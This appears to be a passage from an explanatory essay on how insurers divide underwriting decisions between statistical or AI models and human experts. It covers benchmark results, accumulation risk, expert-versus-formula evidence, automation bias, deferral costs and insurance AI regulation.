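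When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, which The Decoder reports for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and this one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Another harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. Astra did far better with it at every level of reasoning effort in the table:

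| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model is the same in both columns, so most of its remaining failures on the standard harness came from what it lost between moves. OpenAI had made a similar point about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 7.8% on the official harness and 38.3% on OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls the gain a tripling, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the two figures may not be directly comparable.

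Astra's results are strong evidence that current models can work out the rules of a small unfamiliar world and plan with them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, observed that Astra wrote down a game's rules as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand to track what had happened. A reader who knew only the taxi study would seriously underestimate such a system.

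It is less certain how unfamiliar the games still are. Developers have known the format since March and can train models on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test of Claude Opus 5 on a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5's lead over the older Opus 4.8 was much smaller on these games, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. This is one person's benchmark, and the article predates Astra, which may depend less on familiar formats.

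Writing an explicit model of each game can also work well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent that writes a game's rules as a Python program, checks the program and plans with it. The agent scored 99.0% on the public games, though the score is self-reported and anyone can study those games beforehand. An earlier hand-built harness for Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on one they didn't know.

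An insurer cannot find out which customers depend on a cloud company by switching it off, the way players of these games can find out what a button does by pressing it.

### A thousand cyber policies

Accumulation is when many insured losses come from one common cause. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses against cyber losses, and each has a 1% chance of a loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 10 losses a year, and about 19 in a 1-in-200 year.

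Now suppose that 600 of these businesses rely on the same cloud company, which has a disastrous failure once in 200 years. For each of the 600, about half of the 1% chance comes from the cloud company and half from other causes.

| | Independent losses | Shared cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss for each business | 1% | 1% |
| Average losses per year | 10 | 10 |
| Average in a year without a cloud failure | 10 | 7 |
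| Losses in a 1-in-200 year | 19 | About 600 |

If each loss costs €100,000, the bad year costs €60 million instead of €1.9 million. The average cost is €1 million a year in both cases.

As with any 1-in-200-year catastrophe, past claims will probably not reveal the difference. In a year without a cloud failure, the losses are independent, so the data contain no correlation for a model to learn. The insurer would see about seven losses a year and might conclude that it was charging too much.

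A model that assesses one policy at a time misses the problem even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two more businesses apply, identical except that only one uses the cloud company. The model correctly gives each a 1% chance of a loss. But in the year the cloud company fails, the business that uses it adds one loss to the insurer's total, while the other adds about 0.01 on average. Whether the insurer should accept an application therefore depends on the customers it already has.

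To find the link, the insurer needs to know who depends on whom. Asking customers to name their direct suppliers may not be enough. If the 600 businesses are split evenly among three billing companies, the largest group in the insurer's records will have 200 members. The group of 600 appears only if the records also show that all three billing companies run on the same cloud. Once the links are in a database, a simple program can follow them one step at a time, much as a transformer solves the ring problem. Getting the links is harder, because many businesses don't know their suppliers' suppliers.

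Small incidents can fill some of the gaps. If the cloud company has a ten-minute outage, 600 websites may go offline together without anyone making a claim. An insurer that monitored its customers' websites could find the group this way. It would not find businesses that share only a piece of software with an undiscovered flaw, because their systems work normally until someone attacks them all. To find those, it would need a list of the software each customer runs.

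A map of dependencies shows which customers a failure could affect, but not how often failures will happen or how many customers would suffer a loss. If 200 of the 600 businesses could switch to another cloud within an hour, the number of losses might be closer to 400. Engineers can estimate these figures, but the insurer still has to decide how far to trust the estimates. It can act on the map without knowing how likely a failure is. If it could not survive more than 200 losses from one event, it can stop accepting businesses that depend on the same supplier before their number reaches 200, even when every new application looks like a good risk.

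## When human judgement improves on a model

An insurer has good reason to overrule its pricing model and turn away a promising business if too many of the insurer's existing customers use the same cloud company as that business. However, decades of research suggest that people who overrule a formula usually make predictions worse.

### Experts compared with formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies of two ways to predict what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes both. In the clinical method, somebody weighs up the information informally, sometimes after discussing it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure produces the prediction. Meehl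 found about 20 studies in which both methods used the same information, and the clinicians did not clearly do better in any of them. Later reviews added studies in which the clinicians also had interviews or other information that the formula did not use, but these studies did not favour the clinicians either.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. The two methods were often about equally good, but in those cases mechanical prediction is usually cheaper.

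Experts seem good at finding relevant information but less good at combining it. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) therefore recommend a "reasoned rule". Somebody picks six to eight inputs that clearly affect the outcome, and a formula weights them equally. In many settings, such a rule is about as accurate as a statistical model fitted to past outcomes.

An insurer could use a reasoned rule for a new risk because it doesn't require data on past claims. To insure AI agents, underwriters might score how much money each agent can move and how easily a person could reverse its actions. The total score would rank applicants consistently but would not give a price, which depends on how often claims occur. Nobody could check whether these were the right inputs until claims arrived.

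### How far underwriters disagree

A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues consider its key advantage. Experts often give different answers, and Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise". Their 2021 book describes an audit at an insurance company, where underwriters set premiums for identical cases. The median difference was 55% between underwriters and 43% between claims adjusters who assessed identical claims, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected between experts, the median answer was 10%.

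Each percentage is the difference between two judgements divided by their average. The trade site Insurance Thought Leadership, which gives the number of underwriters as 48, uses premiums of $9,500 and $16,700 as an example. The difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, so the two premiums are 55% apart.

Such errors do not cancel out, because customers choose which quotes to accept. Suppose $13,100 is the right premium and a rival charges $14,000. The customer will accept a quote of $9,500 and refuse one of $16,700. The two quotes average $13,100, but the insurer sells only the policies it underprices by $3,600.

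Experience may not reduce noise. Kahneman and colleagues audited two financial firms and found average differences of 48% and 60%, compared with 46% and 62% among employees with at least five years in the job. In an interview, *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (Frueh, 2022), Kahneman suggests this is because underwriters never find out whether they set the right premium. They become more confident anyway because they start to agree with their own earlier decisions.

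An audit of this kind measures how much the underwriters disagree, not how accurate they are. If they all made the same mistake, the audit would find no noise. Averaging four independent quotes halves the noise but does not correct a shared mistake.

A model's errors can do more damage to a whole portfolio than underwriters' errors, because a model's errors are often in the same direction. If underwriters' quotes for 1,000 similar policies were each off by about 50% at random, and customers accepted them all, the total premium would typically be off by only 1.6%. If a shift makes every prediction from a model 10% too low, the total is also 10% too low.

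### The broken leg

In the 1940s, the psychologist Gordon Allport raised a more basic objection to statistical prediction. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending. He was right that knowing more about one person might justify a very different figure. But someone who has to make many of these predictions, and has no other relevant information, will do best by using the 80% figure.

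Meehl gave a famous example of a person knowing something that a formula leaves out. The formula gives, say, a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. We then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula cannot take this into account, because broken legs are too rare in past data to show how much weight they deserve, but anybody can see that he will probably stay at home.

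A model may also lack decisive facts that affect many cases, such as a clinic's new source of referrals or a court ruling on injury awards. It is better to change the model once for these than to rely on every employee to correct each prediction. If awards have risen by 25%, an insurer can add 25% to the expected cost of every injury claim. Overriding a single prediction makes more sense when the fact concerns a single case, such as an inspector's finding that a factory has switched off its sprinklers.

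Overrides do harm when people treat ordinary details as "broken legs", meaning decisive facts that the model lacks. Suppose a model makes yes/no predictions for 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, including all 10 cases where it lacks such a fact. An expert who overrides only those 10 predictions cuts the errors to 90. If the expert also overrides 90 others on hunches no better than chance, about 82 correct predictions become wrong and about 8 wrong ones become right, which raises the total to about 164 errors.

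The better the model, the stronger the evidence needed to override it. If a model is right nine times out of ten, an override makes sense only if the new fact is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the model is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg easily meets this standard, but a bad impression from an interview rarely does. Similarly, Kahneman says in his interview with Frueh that he would let people act on "deal-breakers", but he warns that they give the wrong weight to lesser details.

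### Which overrides help

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests how well bail judges in a large American city make this distinction. The judges decide which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm estimates each defendant's risk of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) and recommends release or detention, but judges often override it.

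A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

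To find out what the successful judges were doing differently, Angelova and colleagues built an algorithm that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded information alone. The successful judges did better than this algorithm, so they were probably using relevant facts missing from the records. The other judges did worse than it, so whatever else they considered seems to have added only noise.

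In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An underwriter would make the same mistake by becoming stricter with every factory after one memorable fire.

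This evidence comes from one city and concerns an algorithm doing the routine task it was built for, so it does not show how judges would compare with an algorithm after a large shift. Still, it suggests that an insurer should find out which of its underwriters make good overrides instead of giving them all the same freedom to override the model. To do this, the insurer would have to assign them comparable cases and wait for the claims.

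Results from retail are also mixed. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment at a car parts seller, in which merchants could override demand forecasts. Their overrides helped in some circumstances but had a negative effect on average. Another study the paper cites concluded that giving store managers discretion may raise profits, because they have better information.

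### People and AI working together

An insurer could also show underwriters the model's prediction and let them make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone and how well the two did together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a similar analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, and the two sets of studies barely overlap.

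Both analyses measure effects in standard deviations, so a value of 0.5 means that performance was half a standard deviation better.

| Human-AI combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI therefore helped people do better, but using only the stronger of the two, people or AI, would on average have been better still. The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because researchers know which was stronger only after the experiment, while an insurer has to choose in advance, and sometimes the stronger one will have done better by luck.

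The 2024 analysis found that it matters greatly which of the two is better. When people did better than the AI on their own, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same design and a 73% accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
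| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, people are most useful as reviewers on tasks they would do better than the model on their own.

Dividing the work between people and AI may be more effective than having both assess the whole case. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only an association, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers made only small checks. Only 171 of its 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the less favourable comparison, between combinations and AI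 alone, depends on a small part of the data.

### Unfamiliar cases and new events

These averages don't show what happens under distribution shift. A model usually becomes less accurate under shift, so the person might become the better of the two, and the combination might beat both. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in 2021 Han Liu and colleagues tested human-AI teams on out-of-distribution examples from three difficult tasks, and that the teams still did no better than the AI alone.

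One experiment is not conclusive, but the result is not surprising, because a shift makes the model worse without giving the person any new knowledge. An underwriter who has only the model's input data must extrapolate too. People have an advantage only if they know something relevant about the new conditions, such as how a remote software update reaches a car's brakes.

Forecasting tournaments ask people to predict new events without a table of similar past cases. Angelova and colleagues cite research on a large, government-funded tournament in which the best forecasters were unusually good at separating signals from noise. Training and other measures improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, not by adding information. AI systems now compete with strong human forecasters on such questions, so people will not necessarily predict new events better. But tournament questions typically have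 answers within months, so organisers can find out who predicts well. Neither a person nor an AI system can build up a track record on losses that happen once in 200 years.

### When to refer a case

Deferral means passing a case from a model to a person under a stated rule. For a case with inputs x, let m(x) be the expected cost of the model's mistakes, e(x) the expected cost of the expert's mistakes and c the cost of a review. If r(x) is 1 for cases the insurer refers and 0 for the others, the average cost per case is

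E[(1 − r(X)) · m(X) + r(X) · (e(X) + c)]

The insurer can choose r separately for each x, so it minimises the average by choosing the cheaper option every time. It should therefore refer a case when

m(x) > e(x) + c

In this example, a mistake costs €10,000 and a review costs €150:

| Case | Model's error rate | Cost if automated | Expert's error rate | Cost if referred | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
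| Familiar | 2% | €200 | 1% | €100 + €150 = €250 | Automate |
| Unfamiliar | 10% | €1,000 | 6% | €600 + €150 = €750 | Refer |

The expert is more accurate in both rows, but on familiar cases the improvement is worth less than the review costs. Unfamiliarity alone does not justify referral. If the expert were wrong about 9% of unfamiliar cases, referral would cost €1,050, and leaving the decision to the model would be better. The insurer might also decline the business.

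### The missing error rate

The rule requires the model's error rate on unfamiliar cases, which a test on past data cannot provide. The model's confidence is a poor substitute because it can stay high even for cases far from the training data. If the model estimates a 2% chance of error for an unfamiliar case, the insurer will expect a cost of €200 and automate the decision. The true expected cost is €1,000, so the insurer loses €250 per case compared with referral, or €250,000 over 1,000 such cases.

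The rule is easier to apply when the insurer has to estimate only p, the probability that a case is unfamiliar. Referral saves €250 if the case is unfamiliar and wastes €50 if it is familiar, so it is worthwhile when 250p > 50(1 − p), that is, when p > 1/6.

Scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs can help to estimate p, but the estimate also depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar cases and 5% of familiar ones. If 2% of all cases are unfamiliar, then 28% of the flagged cases are unfamiliar, and the insurer should refer them. If only 1% are unfamiliar, the share falls to 16%, which is slightly too low to justify referral. The detector can't pick out cases affected by a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because those inputs are still familiar.

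The insurer could estimate the model's error rate on unfamiliar cases directly by following up a sample of them, but the sample would need to be large. If the model is wrong on 10 of 100 cases, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. The insurer should refer these cases only if the rate is above 7.5%, which falls within that range, so even 100 outcomes may not show whether to refer them. Conditions may also have changed again by the time the outcomes are known.

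The expert's error rate on unfamiliar cases is also uncertain. The insurer can check for errors without knowing any outcomes by asking two experts to price the same case separately. If their prices are 55% apart, at least one of them must be badly wrong. If they agree, both could still be wrong, because they may have learned from the same past cases.

Changing conditions can also produce more referrals than the experts can handle, as happened with sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic. An insurer with limited staff would have to refer the cases with the largest difference between m(x) and e(x), but these are often the cases where its estimate of that difference is least reliable.

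Finally, the rule adds up costs case by case, so it ignores accumulation. Somebody also has to review the portfolio as a whole.

### Automation bias

Referral helps only if the expert thinks independently. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice despite good reason to doubt it. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people asked to identify animals got 58.7% of the answers right without help. They were willing to follow a wrong recommendation even on tasks that people mostly got right without one, and so were experts in machine learning.

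People can also become less alert to what a system has left out. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) studied people who labelled medical concepts with a list of suggestions. They often searched for other labels when a case was obviously difficult. But when the researchers removed the right label from lists where users expected to find it, users were less likely to search. This is worrying under concept shift, when an application can look ordinary even though the model's prediction is wrong.

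Experts may follow a recommendation because they want to avoid blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models one possible reason. A judge may have private information that a defendant is low-risk but still follow a recommendation to detain, for fear of the consequences if the release goes wrong. The private information, which was the reason for involving a person, then has no effect on the decision.

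A more subtle mistake is to compromise between the model's prediction and one's own. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research showing that people often combine the two, relying on the algorithm too much when they know better and too little when they don't. For example, a model might predict annual losses of €1,000 from a factory, while an inspector who has found the sprinklers switched off expects €9,000. If the inspector is right, a compromise of €5,000 would still be far too low.

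Automation bias can cancel out the benefit of referral. In the deferral example, the model is wrong about 10% of unfamiliar cases and an expert working independently is wrong about 6%. If the expert simply accepts the model's answer in a share a of these cases, and a is the same for right and wrong answers, referral costs

€150 + a · €1,000 + (1 − a) · €600

This exceeds the €1,000 cost of automation when a is above 62.5%. One remedy is to have experts record their own assessment before they see the model's. The insurer can then also learn which experts improve on the model.

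### Practice and loss of skill

A referral rule also changes experts' work. An underwriter who used to assess 1,000 ordinary applications and 20 strange ones a year may now see only strange ones. The extra practice with difficult cases could improve some skills. But Kahneman and colleagues argue that people develop high skill through years of practice in a predictable environment with quick and clear feedback. Strange cases have little in common with each other, and their outcomes may take years to arrive.

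An expert who no longer sees ordinary cases may also find it harder to recognise what is unusual about a strange one. New underwriters may never learn to do so if the model has taken over the simple work on which their predecessors trained. It is hard to say how quickly such skills fade, because, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, the experiments on human-AI combinations do not establish the effect on learning or skill retention. But in the deferral example, a small decline would eliminate the saving from referral. If the expert's error rate on unfamiliar cases rises from 6% to 8.5%, referral costs €850 + €150 = €1,000, the same as automation.

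The insurer can keep its experts in practice by sending them some familiar cases chosen at random, without telling them which ones these are. In the example, having an expert review a case costs €50 more than automating it, so 1,000 such cases a year would cost an extra €50,000. The cases with quick outcomes would give the experts regular feedback. They would also check the model where nobody suspects a problem, giving the insurer some chance of noticing a concept shift that no detector would flag.

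## How insurers divide decisions between models and people

Human review costs much more relative to the premium in some kinds of insurance than in others. If an underwriter's time costs €60 an hour, a one-hour review takes up 12% of the premium on a €500 motor policy but only 0.12% on a €50,000 cyber policy. An insurer also has to consider whether anyone would notice if the model were wrong.

### Four kinds of business

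The table describes a typical insurer in each kind of business.

| | Personal motor | Property catastrophe | Cyber | Liability for new technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of data | Thousands of claims a year | Many buildings, few disasters | Some small claims, very few large failures | Almost none |
| Delay before losses are known | Days for repairs, years for serious injuries | Months after a disaster, but decades may pass between disasters | Weeks for a ransom attack, years for lawsuits | Often years |
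| Stability of the relations | Mostly gradual change, with occasional jumps | Stable physics, but changing climate and repair costs | Low, because attackers and software change | Low, because the product can change during the policy |
| Opponent | Fraudulent claimants | None behind the storm, some fraud afterwards | Criminals, who cause many of the losses | Sometimes people who manipulate the system |
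| Scope for accumulation | Small, apart from hail, floods and shared software | Very large within a region | Very large through shared suppliers | Possibly very large through shared AI models |

Volume and delay determine how soon an insurer can discover a mistake. Suppose claims follow a Poisson distribution and run 10% above the model's forecast. The excess reaches two standard errors when the forecast total is about 400 claims. A motor insurer with 100,000 policies and a forecast of 0.064 claims per policy expects 6,400 claims a year, so it reaches that total in about three weeks. An insurer with 1,000 cyber policies expects 10 claims a year and would need 40 years. For a storm with a yearly chance of 1 in 200, it would take 80,000 years.

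Cyber insurers can shorten the wait by pooling their records. If a hundred of them did so and their claims were independent, a 40-year wait would shrink to about five months. Pooling helps much less with storms on one coast, because every insurer there has recorded the same storms. It also helps little with the rare failure of a big cloud company.

### Which decisions suit a model

A motor insurer can let a model price and accept ordinary policies and pay small claims, because most errors will soon show up in the outcomes. Its experts are usually more useful correcting the model than reviewing individual applications. Serious injuries, suspected fraud and kinds of car missing from the data are better referred to a person.

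An insurer needs an expert scenario to estimate what a faulty software update could cost, because neither the model nor a review of single policies will show this. In an expert scenario, specialists assume that an event has happened and work out the total loss, without first having to agree on how likely the event is. For example, engineers might estimate how many insured cars share the same braking software and how many would crash before the manufacturer could fix it.

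In property catastrophe business, a model can also price a single house, but only after specialists have supplied the storms and the damage curves. Most of the human effort should go into these inputs, since a wrong storm frequency affects the price of every house on the coast. It makes sense to refer large or unusual buildings to a person, because an inspector may find something missing from the records. The number of houses to insure on one coast is a decision about the whole portfolio, and scenarios are a natural way to make it.

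Cyber insurers have enough small claims for a model to screen small businesses, for example by checking whether their software is out of date. But attackers read the same security advice as their victims, so people who follow current attacks have to keep revising what the model checks. Larger businesses need an underwriter. Insurers can use a scenario, such as the failure of a cloud company, to work out how many customers they can afford to insure that rely on the same supplier. People have to choose that limit, but a simple program can then enforce it more reliably than an underwriter with a sales target.

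When insurers cover liability for new technology, a model can gather documents and compare policy wordings, but a person has to decide what to cover and up to what limit. Only scenarios can give some idea of the total possible loss. An article by the law firm Browne Jacobson on Mondaq suggests that continuous monitoring could partly replace the loss history that insurers lack. The insurer would receive data on an AI system's errors, how often people override it and every update. A customer without such monitoring might get a lower limit or no cover.

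Monitoring could make this business a little more like motor insurance, because small failures would show up within days. It would still provide few examples of rare disasters. It could also lead to new disputes, according to the article, because insurers could cite gaps in the logs or unanswered alerts as reasons not to pay a claim. The article draws on the views of the head of Raids AI, which has a commercial interest in monitoring.

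### What insurers report

Many insurers appear to use AI, but few appear to have gone very far. AM Best, a credit rating agency specialising in insurance, surveyed more than 150 insurers and managing general agents (firms that underwrite on an insurer's behalf) and published the results in April 2026. About 41% said they were using AI across core business areas, and nearly 20% considered themselves advanced. Of those that had introduced AI, 63% reported a small improvement in productivity and staff satisfaction, and 11% reported a significant one. Respondents felt that AI could not yet fully replicate roles that need judgement and accountability. They may be right, but the survey measures opinion, and people tend to think their own work is hard to replace.

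*AI for Better Insurance* (Bratanova, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) lists the five tasks that interest Australian insurers most: sorting and processing claims, detecting fraud, underwriting, predicting the impact of natural disasters, and compliance. The researchers work for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, but the Insurance Council of Australia commissioned the report and the council's members helped to choose the five tasks. The list is therefore good evidence of what insurers want to do, but weaker evidence of where AI works best.

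The same report cites Australia's financial regulator, which counted 624 uses of AI at banks, lenders, insurers and financial advisers. Firms had introduced or begun developing 57% of them within the previous two years. Most of these systems are too new to have a track record on anything that takes years to resolve, such as a serious injury claim.

Actuaries, who calculate insurers' prices and reserves, have mostly used AI lightly. Ingram's *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)* reports that about 80% of the actuaries who answered a Society of Actuaries survey in summer 2025 used AI, most of them for less than five hours a week. In South Africa, a KPMG director said in ITWeb's *Local insurers go solo amid AI policy vacuum* that insurers used AI for routine claims and underwriting, but that he had not seen one let an AI agent carry out a whole actuarial valuation. He cited complexity, cost and a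 lack of trust in AI without human oversight.

In December 2026, the Society of Actuaries (2026) announced the first report of a joint project with MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the research as exploratory. The research's main finding is that generative AI is straining the controls insurers built for deterministic models. A deterministic model returns the same price for the same application, so a colleague can repeat the calculation and check it. A language model that summarises an inspection report may mention the broken sprinklers in one run and omit them in the next, so checking one summary gives less assurance about the others. Because the study is exploratory, it cannot establish how common this problem is.

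Two executives at CFC, a British specialist insurer, have argued that people should make underwriting decisions. Justin Camara, the head of its American business, takes the position in the title of *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them* (Sellers, 2026). CFC also requires an underwriter to approve every quote, according to *CFC transformation chief on making change work for brokers* (Davis, 2026). CFC sells specialist cover through brokers, so its underwriters' expertise is part of what it offers. Its position makes sense for cyber and new technology, where claims would take a long time to reveal a bad model. But the approval rule does not show how much thought underwriters give each quote.

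Its competitor Cowbell emphasises speed. Insurance Age's *Cowbell co-founder* reports the company as saying that a system combining AI agents with human underwriters produces some quotes in minutes instead of days or weeks, and that new business has grown by 53% since the system was introduced. The growth may be due to customers liking quick answers or to prices that are too low, and only later claims will show which.

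Most of the evidence on how well insurers supervise these systems comes from companies that sell software for doing so. IT-Online's *Insurers looking to build trust, value in AI* (2026) describes a survey that the software company SAS commissioned. In it, 51% of insurers said they lacked effective data governance, and only 9% combined high trust in AI with strong safeguards. Over 40% either distrusted reliable systems or trusted unproven ones.

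Banks, which have used statistical models for decades, don't seem to be much further ahead than insurers. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports that in a survey of 300 banking leaders by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 19% had real-time monitoring for drift and 36% continuously retrained or updated their models. Real-time monitoring can't detect a change in defaults before borrowers default, and continuous retraining can be harmful when the latest data are unusual, so these low figures are less alarming than they look. It is more worrying that 42% had no defined way to switch off a model that crossed preset limits.

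### The case for full automation

In the same survey, 76% of banks expected AI to make credit and risk decisions autonomously and at scale by 2031. Supporters of full automation can point to the evidence that formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, and that most people who override a formula make the result worse. A model also treats identical customers the same way, while underwriters' quotes for the same case can differ by half. A human review of a €500 policy could easily cost more than any improvement is worth.

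Asianet Newsable's *Agentic AI* covers a report by the Actuaries Institute, Australia's professional body for actuaries, on AI agents that deal with customers. The institute argues that having people review every interaction would defeat the purpose of using an agent. It recommends strong statistical checks and an easy way for customers to dispute decisions. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time makes 10,000 mistakes in a million cases, so an insurer that automates its claims may need more people to handle complaints.

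The institute notes that overturned rejections can be an early sign of a faulty model. But they reveal only some of its errors, because overpaid customers have no reason to complain and many people whose claims are wrongly refused never appeal. Insurers therefore still need random checks, even if complaining is easy.

Insurers can also let software approve claims but refer possible refusals to people. The American insurer Lemonade has long advertised that its software pays some claims within seconds, and in 2021 it said that it never let AI reject claims or cancel policies. An insurer can easily afford to pay €200 by mistake for a stolen bicycle, but a customer wrongly refused €20,000 for a burnt kitchen may be unable to cook at home for months. Fraudsters can learn what the software pays for, however, so the insurer has to cap automatic payments and inspect some of them.

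Even people who expect AI to take over more decisions often want limits. In *Insurance AI's Next Test* (Blosfield, 2026), the head of ACORD Solutions Group, which supplies data services to insurers, says AI can make very good decisions but insurers should not automate everything without guardrails. He puts most weight on verified data. His company has a commercial interest in that view, although bad data do cause many failures.

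The case for full automation seems strong for ordinary motor policies and small claims. It is much weaker for property catastrophe, large cyber risks and new technology, because the insurer might not discover the model's errors until they had ruined the company.

### Rules on monitoring and oversight

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest insurance rules to AI that insurers use to assess risks and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, which it classes as high-risk. This class doesn't include any of the four kinds of business in the table or the handling of health insurance claims. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

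The act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop them. An insurer that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 72, the company that provides the system must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. An insurer that builds its own life insurance pricing model will often have both sets of duties.

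Most other insurance models in the EU come under existing insurance law. In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion on how national supervisors should apply that law to AI. EIOPA expects insurers to assess the risk of each system and choose proportionate measures, including good records, human oversight and checks that the system stays accurate throughout its use. It gives principles instead of numbers, so a motor insurer must decide for itself how large an error should trigger an alarm.

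US states regulate insurance, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. Roughly half the states have issued it, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. Wisconsin's version covers comparing a model's performance before and after deployment. The NAIC bulletin asks each insurer for a written programme that covers governance, testing and model drift. Insurers can use lighter controls where the risk to consumers is smaller, which depends partly on how far people are involved in the final decision. That is reasonable if the people really decide, but it could also reward an insurer for adding a reviewer who approves everything.

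New York went further in July 2024, asking insurers in its guidance on underwriting and pricing to test for unfair discrimination and to describe how they monitor their AI systems' use and performance. According to Mondaq, Colorado is the only state to have imposed new requirements through legislation. California may add its own rules. In *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*, the state's Department of Insurance invites insurers and the public to a workshop on 15 December 2026.

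California will also require insurers to assess how climate change, AI and cyber attacks could affect their finances, as Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports. This requirement is consistent with the case for expert scenarios, because insurers cannot estimate these effects from past claims alone.

In the United States, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 requires actuaries to understand a model's important weaknesses and limits, and to check that it suits its purpose. They must also disclose when they rely on someone else's model that they cannot fully examine. The duty to understand a model is harder to meet with a large language model, because even its developer only partly understands how it works. InsuranceNewsNet's *Expert suggests AI ‘broadening’ actuarial mindset in insurance* reports that standards on AI and big data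 may change.

The NAIC has drafted optional questions for examiners to use in checking what insurers do, and twelve states began testing them in March 2026. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) describes the draft that was due to go before the NAIC's November meeting for adoption. Examiners may ask whether the people who validate a model are independent of those who built it, and which changes make the insurer validate it again. They can also ask for documents to support the answers.

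The new draft lets examiners exclude some models, including generalized linear models, the traditional formulas for setting insurance prices. Insurers had argued for excluding static and transparent models, and regulators already see such formulas when insurers file their rates. But a transparent formula can go out of date as easily as a neural network, as the simple motor model based on age did. The exclusion is safer for motor insurance, where insurers can base each new filing on thousands of recent claims, than for lines with few claims.

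### When a person signs but the model decides

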